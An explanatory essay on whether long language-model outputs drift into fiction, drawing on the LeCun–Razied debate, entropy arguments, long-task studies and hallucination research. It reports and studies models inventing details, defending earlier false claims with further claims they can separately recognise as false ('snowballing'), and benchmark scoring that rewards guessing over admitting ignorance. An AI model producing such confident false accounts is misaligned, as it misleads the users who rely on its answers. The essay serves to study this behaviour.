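The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* sets out a defence of LeCun by the user Razied and several replies. Like Barnes, Razied expects a model's own output to take it further and further from its training text. In Razied's example, ChatGPT analyses a game of chess and eventually writes something like "the queen was captured" when the queen is still on the board. This mistake does not appear in chess books, so they contain no examples of how to continue after it. The model carries on as if the statement were true and ends up with nonsensical moves.

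Razied thinks the remedy would be a collection of the model's own mistakes, each followed by a correction, and expects it would have to be many times larger than the internet. The post's author disagrees, arguing that the model only needs to learn to correct small deviations before they grow. It may learn general ways of doing so, since human language can describe reasoning as well as state its results.

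The writer Gwern replies that LeCun is "trivially wrong", because "inner monologue works". A model that writes out its reasoning can arrive at a wrong answer, notice the problem and revise it. The probability of error goes up and then down again, which is impossible if errors only accumulate. This refutes the no-recovery assumption by showing that r is above zero in some tasks, but it doesn't show how large r is. The argument is most convincing where the model can detect the error, as when it finds a wrong product by multiplying the numbers again, and less convincing for an error like a wrong birthplace, which the model can't detect by rereading "Whitby".

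Gwern also suspects that chess notation is an unusually bad case because it is so terse. Another commenter's experiment fits this suspicion. A version of ChatGPT misplaced a white rook nine times out of ten when the description of a row listed three empty squares by name, but only four times out of ten when it said "three empty squares". Razied later tried GPT-4, which played legal moves against a chess program for more than twenty turns before losing track of its king and rooks and suggesting three illegal moves. These are informal trials of old models, but they show that the error rate depends heavily on the model and the wording.

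In response to Gwern, Razied separates two claims. One is that factual errors become steadily more likely, which Razied agrees inner monologue refutes. The other is that sampled text quickly becomes extremely improbable as human text, and for this Razied gives a derivation. Let p be the distribution of human text and q that of the model's text. The entropy of a distribution, H, measures how unpredictable each token is on average. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about exp(−n H(p)). A text sampled from the model has a typical probability, under the human distribution, of about

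exp(−n [H(q) + D(q‖p)])

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q differs from p and is zero only if they are identical. Compared with a typical human text, the sampled one is therefore less probable by a factor of exp(−nτ), where

τ = H(q) + D(q‖p) − H(p)

If τ is positive, the gap grows exponentially with the text's length. At τ = 0.01, a text of 1,000 tokens is about 22,000 times less probable than a typical human one.

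Razied argues that τ must be positive because H(q) is larger than H(p). The reasoning is that a perfect predictor with unlimited context would have the entropy of human text, so a real model, which has less information, must be more uncertain. But this applies to a model's uncertainty when it predicts human text, and H(q) is the entropy of the text the model writes. Lowering the temperature reduces that entropy, and always choosing the most probable token makes it zero.

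Suppose, for example, that "human text" is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and that the model always produces heads. The coin has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of producing a hundred heads in a row. Its chance of producing any particular sequence with ten tails, the typical number, is about 1 in 130 trillion. The model's output is far more probable under the coin than a typical sequence, so τ is negative, even though the output is easy to tell apart from the coin's.

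### Measured entropy, and the step to untruth

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that the entropy per word rises as GPT-2 and an older type of network generate text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the test on base models from four families, with up to about 70 billion parameters. The models continued 128-token openings of Wikipedia passages, and similar openings of stories and computer programs, for up to 1,024 tokens. Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of these continuations with each model's log loss on human text, which is its average surprise at the real next token. Log loss cannot be lower than the entropy of human text, so a model whose own text has entropy above its log loss has too much entropy. The log loss stayed roughly level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy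 of the models' own text kept rising above it.

So Razied's assumption holds for base models that sample from their full distribution. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose, and Cao and colleagues estimate that reducing the mismatch by a factor of ten could take ten billion times as much data. They explain this with a simple model in which a rare token, seen only once in training, enters the context and derails what follows. Human language has so many rare words and ideas that more data always brings new ones.

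Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, lowers the entropy of the model's output, so its continuations vary less. In the largest tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested, this entropy was lower than the log loss on human text. It may not have been lower than the entropy of human text, which the log loss overestimates, but Razied's inequality cannot be taken for granted in the chat models most people use. The divergence D could still make τ positive.

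Base models also fail differently from how the drift thesis predicts. Text with too much entropy reads as incoherent and text with too little becomes repetitive, whereas the thesis predicts a coherent account of another world. The rising entropy of base models is better evidence for Barnes's expectation that long outputs become strange than for a steady drift into fiction.

Razied's remaining step is to infer that an improbable text is untrue, which the post's author rejects. Over a long text, tiny differences in style can produce an enormous difference in probability. Suppose a biographer of Marlow writes "whilst" wherever most people would write "while", and that each choice is half as likely as the alternative. After forty of them, the biography is about a trillion times less probable than the same text with "while", yet every claim in it can still be true. Conversely, a mistake copied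 from a well-known obituary may be the most probable thing to write. The post's author argues that each next step should make sense given what precedes it, and that the model doesn't need to reproduce a probable sequence as a whole.

Razied came to agree with much of this and withdrew the claim that language models are doomed. Razied's revised view, which is more useful for the drift thesis, is that different abilities may hold up over different lengths. Grammar may never fail, because the internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, from which a model can learn to carry on normally. Trouble is more likely where "thinking is not done in public", so Razied expects scientific papers to be harder than forum posts. Biographies are like papers in this respect, because a biographer who finds a wrong birthplace in a draft removes it before publication, and few published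 biographies give a wrong birthplace and correct it later. A base model has therefore seen few examples of recovery from the errors that matter here, which is a reason to expect a low r for them. Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model's own drafts could supply the missing examples.

### What long tasks show

The constant-rate assumption is easier to test than the others, because some tasks have a single correct answer at every step. *LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on carrying out procedures, with the instructions and the necessary information in the prompt. In one task, the model follows a route through a list of cities, each with one onward connection. In another, it tracks where a character in a story believes an object is. An answer to either task counts as correct only if every step is correct.

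If the error rate per step is constant, the logarithm of accuracy should fall in proportion to length. The table shows the scores this predicts for the longest versions, extrapolated from the scores at about 2,000 tokens. The longest versions average 5,800 tokens for routes and 7,900 for beliefs.

| Model and task | Accuracy at about 2,000 tokens | Constant-rate prediction for the longest version | Measured accuracy |
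|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, routes | 77% | 47% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, beliefs | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, routes | 96% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, beliefs | 71% | 26% | 28% |

Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison, starting from scores at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. They found that accuracy generally fell faster than it would at a constant rate, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro on these two tasks.

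These models date from 2024, but a later study found the same pattern more sharply. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, without calculators or other tools, on repetitive tasks such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. On all 19 combinations of model and task, the results ruled out a constant, independent chance of error at each step. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed. That length ranged from 7 to 344 steps, far too short for the context window to be the cause.

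So LeCun's formula was too optimistic for these tasks. Flawless answers became rare faster than it predicts, so first mistakes must have become more likely. Earlier mistakes in the same answer can't explain this, because there are none before the first. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but they leave the mechanism open. They put ten problems in each prompt, so a mistake in one problem could have affected the next. Ye and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by dividing the correct output into four parts and giving the model all the correct preceding parts before it wrote the next one. Accuracy was still lower in the later parts, which shows that length causes errors even when the text so far is entirely correct.

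Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models could do the first step almost perfectly, but even the best in the initial test, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through fifteen turns without a mistake. They then replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with answers containing a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, and it dropped further as the share of errors increased. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, so the drop was not simply old errors carried forward, and in terms of the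 two-state chain, earlier errors had raised e.

Larger models also became less accurate at the next step when their history contained errors, but reasoning models did not. This is the best evidence in this section that a model need not treat its past errors as a pattern to continue. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. None of these experiments includes the leading models of 2026. Long agent runs now often succeed, so the lengths at which accuracy collapsed are probably out of date.

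The tasks also differ from Marlow's biography because the prompt contained everything the model needed, yet the model still invented details. Ye and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's errors in copying information from web pages and found made-up details in seven, such as a wrong street name in an address. In 10 of 20 faulty travel plans, the model had relied on direct flights that did not exist. But a model that adds the wrong number or skips a row has usually made a mistake on something it could have got right. For Marlow's birthplace, it has no right answer available, so the error rate depends on how often it writes a town anyway.

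## Why a model invents a detail instead of stopping

After "Edith Marlow was born in", a model can assign nearly all its probability to town names but spread it across several towns. Suppose there are four candidates, and the correct one is Bristol. The table gives invented probabilities for Marlow and for a famous botanist who was also born in Bristol. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and temperature 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

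| Subject and temperature | Bristol | Norwich | Whitby | Penzance | Chance of a false birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow, 1 | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% | 72% |
| Marlow, 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% | 69% |
| Famous botanist, 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Famous botanist, 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

Lowering the temperature almost eliminates the errors about the famous botanist, because those came from unlucky sampling, but it hardly helps with Marlow, because the model hasn't learned her birthplace. At temperature 0 it would always write "Bristol", which happens to be right. If Norwich had been two points more likely and Bristol two points less, every copy of the biography would put her birth in Norwich, and comparing copies wouldn't reveal the error. Separate models with similar training data might also invent the same town.

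The model's best chance to stop comes a few words earlier. After "Edith Marlow", it could continue with "was born in" or with something like "whose birthplace is unknown". If the first has a probability of 95% and the second 5%, the model names a false town in 0.95 × 0.72 = 68% of biographies. The 5% reflects how often biographers write that a birthplace is unknown, not how often the model lacks the answer. Biographers who don't know a birthplace usually look it up or leave it out, so their published text rarely contains an admission of ignorance for a model to learn from.

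### Repeating, rambling and inventing

A model that has run out of facts may invent a detail, but it can also produce much less convincing text. Ivgi and colleagues distinguished three "fallback behaviours": repeating earlier text, producing degenerate text that rephrases itself or follows an empty pattern, and hallucinating. They provoked these behaviours by asking for more facts than exist. For example, one prompt introduced a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five.

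They ran such prompts on Pythia, a family of open models of eight sizes trained on the same data. The small models mostly repeated earlier answers. The larger ones repeated themselves less and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones. When the prompts asked about people who don't exist, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the models abstained. Inventing a plausible manga title takes some knowledge of what manga titles are like, which may be why the weakest models invented answers least often.

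More training had the same effect as more parameters. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself early in training, and later gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Instruction-tuned models also repeated themselves less and invented more than their base versions. Random sampling helped models break out of loops, but it also made them invent more and give fewer correct answers. Within a single list the order was reversed, and a model that had run out of correct answers first invented some and then repeated itself.

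The drift thesis depends on models inventing details, because a model that repeats itself adds nothing to the world its text describes. In these experiments, better models invented more. The demand for 25 items wasn't the only cause, since the trends persisted when the prompt named no number. But when Ivgi and colleagues asked models, by instruction or by example, to stop once they ran out of facts, Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often stopped by changing the topic. Ivgi and colleagues still concluded that fallback behaviours were unavoidable in the pretrained models of the time. That was reasonable in 2024, but chat models have since become much better at declining to answer, and some now decline most of the time when they don't know the answer.

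### Why training favours a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper explains such errors separately for each stage of training.

The first part shows that a base model will make such errors even if its training data contain none. It compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted come from the training text, and half are random errors. A language model can do this sorting if it accepts a statement whenever its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid responses, then

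error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small.

If a person's birthday never appeared in training and the text always states a date, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It is therefore wrong about every true statement, and true statements make up half of the test. The two valid responses are the right date and "I don't know". Because the model accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

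Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such facts will come up from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose we remove one statement of someone's birthday at random. The remaining data still contain that birthday unless it was stated only once. The share of one-off statements therefore indicates how often the next statement will concern a birthday missing from the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

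A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict real text poorly, because real text often states details such as birthdays. The errors come from imitating that text. Kalai and colleagues stress that their argument doesn't depend on producing one word at a time. A system that composed whole biographies at once would still have to fill in a birthplace. Inventing details is therefore a separate problem from the compounding of errors that worried LeCun.

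After pretraining, developers could train the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess about Marlow's birthplace with a 28% chance of being right scores 0.28 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. Tuning a model to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank an admission of ignorance below a reasonable answer containing a hallucination.

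Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, so the guess about Marlow now earns 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 points, and the model does better to decline.

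Kalai and colleagues support this argument about incentives with a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it invented less. Human raters' preferences are another possible cause, which changing the benchmarks would not remove. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward models used in later training learn this preference.

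A stronger claim is that no training could ever stop models from hallucinating. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a non-hallucinating system would be easy to build, because it could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise respond "I don't know". The two results are compatible if failing to answer counts as disagreeing with the truth. Kalai and colleagues' result matters more for the drift thesis, because a model that declines to name Marlow's birthplace adds nothing false to her biography.

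### Recognising a name

To decline at the right moment, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components, often called features, that are easier to interpret.

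Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the "unknown" features responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film title "20 Angry Men", but not to the correct names. To test whether these features affect the answer, Ferrando and colleagues changed their strength as the chat version of Gemma 2 answered questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had otherwise refused to answer questions about. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

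These features were already present in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training seems to have given an existing signal a new use. The features also affected how the model looks up facts. Later parts of the network extract details from a name by attending to it. A "known" signal increased this attention, while an "unknown" signal reduced it.

In 2025, circuit tracing, a method for following how features influence one another, gave similar results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote an answer like "I can't say" seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin, it apologises that it has no definite record of him. Without the chat format, however, it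 continues a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball".

The arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which held back the refusal. When experimenters suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. This is only part of the mechanism, since the interventions had to be unusually strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

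So a model may be most likely to invent a birthplace for someone it has heard of but knows little about. If Marlow's name appears in a few fern catalogues, the model may recognize it well enough not to refuse, even though no catalogue mentions where she was born. A better signal would reflect whether the model knows the particular answer, not just the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature of this kind in an earlier Gemma chat model. The feature distinguished a question the model answered correctly from one it answered wrongly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but far from enough to prevent every invention. All of these experiments used short prompts about a single fact, so they don't show whether the same signals would interrupt a model three pages into a biography.

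### How often current models decline

The obvious objection to the second premise of the drift argument is that a model can decline to supply details it doesn't know, and developers increasingly train models to do so. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests this with 6,000 questions across several professional fields. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, which amounts to the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. Scores range from −100 to 100. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

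As of April 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 33. The leader on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, has 54. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The newsletter writer karozieminski lists the rates for three models from the spring and notes that GPT-5.5's rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of its answers were wrong. The test's score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so two of the published figures are enough to calculate the others.

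| Model and version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon answer about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gives roughly eight times as many wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of 4%. A capable model therefore doesn't have to invent an answer whenever it lacks one. Declining doesn't require much knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the September version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

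Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model on the October list, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions without search, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. A developer may accept the additional wrong answers because a model that declines more often also withholds some answers it would have got right.

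Under the drift thesis, declining has an advantage over guessing that a test score can't fully capture. If "Her birthplace is unknown" means only that the model has no record of it, the biography could still describe the real world, and later pages have no false birthplace to build on. In the two-state chain from the previous section, more abstention lowers e, the chance that a text goes off track at each statement. If e falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the text never recovers, the chance of being off track after 300 statements falls from 95% to 26%. A test made of separate questions can't measure r, the probability that a text recovers.

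Low hallucination rates also add up over a long text. Suppose Marlow's biography has twenty places where the model lacks a fact, and that it invents a detail in each one independently at its benchmark hallucination rate. At 86%, it would invent about 17 details. At 11%, it would invent about two, with a 90% chance of at least one, and even at 4% the chance of at least one would be 56%. If the only invented detail is "Whitby", the model could still go on to write that Marlow went to school there. Real biographies will differ from this estimate, partly because a writer can skip a topic that a test question forces a model to address.

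## Whether a model keeps to what it has invented

If a model wrongly gives Edith Marlow's birthplace as Whitby, her biography drifts only if the model then treats Whitby as true and makes further claims that depend on it. The best-known evidence that models do this comes from their answers to yes-or-no questions, which are much shorter than a biography.

### Hallucination snowballing

In 2023, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the experimenters asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) calls this hallucination snowballing, in which a model supports an earlier false claim with another that it can recognise as false when asked about it separately.

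The experiment used three sets of 500 questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. Another asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. A wrong answer needs a specific false claim to back it up, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight. The models always supplied one. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about that claim in a new conversation.

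| Model | Wrong answers | False supporting claims recognised separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% | 4% |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% | 67% |

The figures are averages over the three sets. The models made most of the false supporting claims despite having the information to reject them. This is the harmful kind of dependence, in which an earlier error leads a model to make another that it would otherwise have avoided.

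For example, GPT-4 answered "Yes" when asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. It said he graduated from Bowdoin College in 1827 and later went to the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When asked separately where Hale had studied, it named only Bowdoin. The original answer thus kept the true college and added an invented law school, which made Hale's education compatible with the "Yes". The world it describes differs from ours about as little as the "Yes" allows, which is how inventions should spread if the drift thesis is right.

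A bias towards answering "No" may account for some of the models' errors and some of their apparent ability to recognise them. Every number in the first set was prime, so a model that always answered "No" to such questions would get all 500 wrong. The same model would get every follow-up question about a false factor right, because the correct answer to a question like "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is "No". The bias can't fully explain the recognition, since GPT-4 also named the college that Hale really attended. Checking a proposed factor is also easier than finding one, which may account for some of the gap between what the models wrote and what they could recognise.

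### Answering before reasoning

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is too little to test a large number for primality or trace a route through a large network. The opening word is therefore often a guess, and the explanation that follows must agree with it to be coherent. Working through the problem before answering might have prevented the false answer.

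Changing how the software picks tokens did not help. Error rates stayed similar at higher temperatures. The experimenters also tried beam search with LLaMA2, and the average error rate stayed the same. Beam search keeps several candidate texts going at once, so that one with a better opening can overtake one with a bad opening.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question worked much better for the two OpenAI models, as the last column of the table shows, but it didn't help LLaMA2. When GPT-4 still went wrong, it usually supported the error with claims it could reject when asked about them separately. In one worked solution, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then tried to continue its route on the nonexistent one. The instruction also helped less when each question contained three problems. GPT-3.5 then got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57% wrong,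 often because they answered before working everything out.

Reasoning models should be less prone to this trap because they write out their working before they answer, but they can also commit to a guess within that working. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a factual question on which gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, considered a few possibilities and then declined to answer. When made to reason for longer, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" and answered wrongly. In longer reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier and recurred more often, frequently with made-up details. This example is closer to Marlow's case than the prime numbers are, because a model can check a factor by division but has no way to calculate a birthplace.

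That analysis covers one model's reasoning, and the wider evidence is mixed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on simple factual questions. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that longer reasoning gives a model more chances both to make errors and to correct them, so a fair test has to count both.

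*PHRBench* (2026) tests how 18 models respond to a false statement in the prompt. A model may accept the statement, work around it or correct it. Larger models corrected such statements more often, but it was still relatively rare for a model to both correct the statement and reach the right answer. Because the statement comes from the prompt, this tests whether models defer to their context in general, not to their own inventions.

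### When one false claim follows another

A model answering a yes-or-no question is practically forced to defend its opening word, whereas one writing a biography can move on to other facts. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked, one by one, the claims in long factual answers from Qwen3, a family of open models. It tested whether an unsupported claim, one for which the check found no evidence, makes the next claim more likely to be unsupported too.

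In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% of those that followed an unsupported claim, a ratio of 1.08. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the rates were 29% and about 50%, a ratio of 1.71. The larger model was therefore less likely to start inventing, but each unsupported claim caused a larger increase in the risk that the next would be unsupported too.

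Even so, about half of the larger model's claims that followed an unsupported one were supported. In the two-state chain, this corresponds to a recovery probability r of about 0.5, far above the near-zero values required for the drift thesis to hold. The comparison is rough, because the chain assumes that r stays the same throughout a text. The earlier unsupported claim also remains in the text after a supported one follows it, and can still affect later pages.

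False claims can also cluster without depending on one another. If a model has a lot of information about Marlow's ferns and none about her childhood, its claims about her childhood will tend to be false even if it produces each one independently. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This excludes subjects the model has no information about, but gaps in its information about more familiar subjects could still explain the effect.

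An intervention gives better evidence of cause and effect. Chakrabarti used a stronger model as a reference and changed a smaller model's token probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. The change kept the average disagreement between the two models the same but made it vary less across candidate tokens. In six models from three families, this prevented between 21% and 60% of the unsupported claims that would have come next. The way a model continues after one invention therefore seems to contribute to the next. But the stronger model also contains more factual knowledge, which may account for some of the improvement. The work is a single-author preprint, and other groups would need to repeat it.

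Chakrabarti also found that the models' uncertainty rose sharply at the first unsupported claim and halved by the next token. The models also appeared more certain of later false claims in a run than of the first, as measured by how much resampled answers differ in meaning. For example, a model may be uncertain when it first writes "Whitby" but more certain when it goes on to describe Whitby's schools.

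### The number of plausible continuations

If each invention limits what can sensibly come next, a model should have fewer and fewer options as it writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the number of options with a quantity they call the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the output and H is its entropy, the total uncertainty about which text the model will produce. The branching factor B would be 4 for a model that always chose evenly among four tokens, and 1 for a model whose next token was always certain. An output of N tokens has effectively Bᴺ plausible versions, so ten tokens have about 62 billion versions if B is 12, but only about six if B is 1.2.

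Nobody can list every text a model might write, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs for each prompt. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy at every token. For long ones, they used the average of −log(probability) over the tokens the model sampled, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer. The result tends to be too low, because 50 samples miss many rare continuations.

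In tests on Llama models, with tasks that included exam questions, news articles and stories, the branching factor usually fell as the text went on. Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced it by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Part of this reduction seems to come from the form of the answer rather than its facts, since a base model's output also narrowed when a tuned model supplied a few words early on.

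To find out why the branching factor falls, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then usually declined again, in both base and tuned models. Unexpected news in the middle of a task, such as an event that ruined part of a plan, also raised it. So the decline depends on what is in the context, and new information can partly reverse it.

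These results seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who found that the entropy of base models' own text rises with length. Sampling may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues let the models sample from all tokens, whereas Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. This excludes most of the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues think derail a text.

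The narrowing fits the idea that a model commits to a world, but it also happens without an invented one. Before Marlow has a birthplace, she could plausibly have gone to school in any of twenty towns. Once the text says she was born in Whitby, most of the probability may go to one town. A true biography would narrow in the same way after giving Bristol as the birthplace. The branching factor also fell when the prompt was a string of random characters, which describes no world. Text that repeats itself has a low branching factor too.

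The measure also counts tokens rather than meanings, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If a model might write either "She was born in Whitby" or "Whitby was her birthplace", the branching factor counts two options, even though both describe the same world. A low value also doesn't show which option the model favours. A model could give "Bristol" a very high probability as the next word twenty pages after it wrote that Marlow had never been there.

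As further evidence of commitment, Yang and colleagues cut off a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. Accuracy fell, more sharply for the later cut, and they conclude that the model had locked itself into a path. This is hard to interpret, because if the same model writes the new endings with the same settings, the completed answers should on average be as accurate as the originals, however committed the model is. The drop must therefore have some other cause, such as a difference in how they sampled or selected the answers.

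### Contradictions in long stories

Researchers can test directly whether a model keeps to its inventions by having it write something long and looking for contradictions. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts provided only a minimal plot, and others an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a fixed beginning and ending to connect.

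OpenAI's o4-mini then picked out passages that might conflict, compared them in pairs and quoted the evidence for each contradiction. Li and colleagues divided the errors into five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and geography of the setting, factual details, and narrative style. In one example, a patient is called Michael Johnson in his hospital file and Robert Wilson on his identity card. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. Errors in factual details and timelines were the most common. Some of the errors in these categories, such as abandoned plot lines and changes of tone, are not logical contradictions.

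| Model | Average story length in words | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

The last column averages the rates of individual stories, so it does not exactly match the other two. GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were about seven times as long.

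The true error counts are probably higher than those in the table. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and the automatic checker found 55% of them. Two professional novelists who read the same stories found only 17%, so a text can contradict itself without most readers noticing. The checker also raised false alarms, which made up about 12% of its reports. If the checker performs equally well on errors that models make spontaneously, the true counts are about 1.6 times those in the table. It can also mistake a deliberate twist for an error, because it treats whatever comes first in the story as correct.

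The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Length therefore predicted DeepSeek's errors much better than Claude's, but a correlation doesn't measure how fast errors increase with length. The two models made nearly the same number of errors per 10,000 words.

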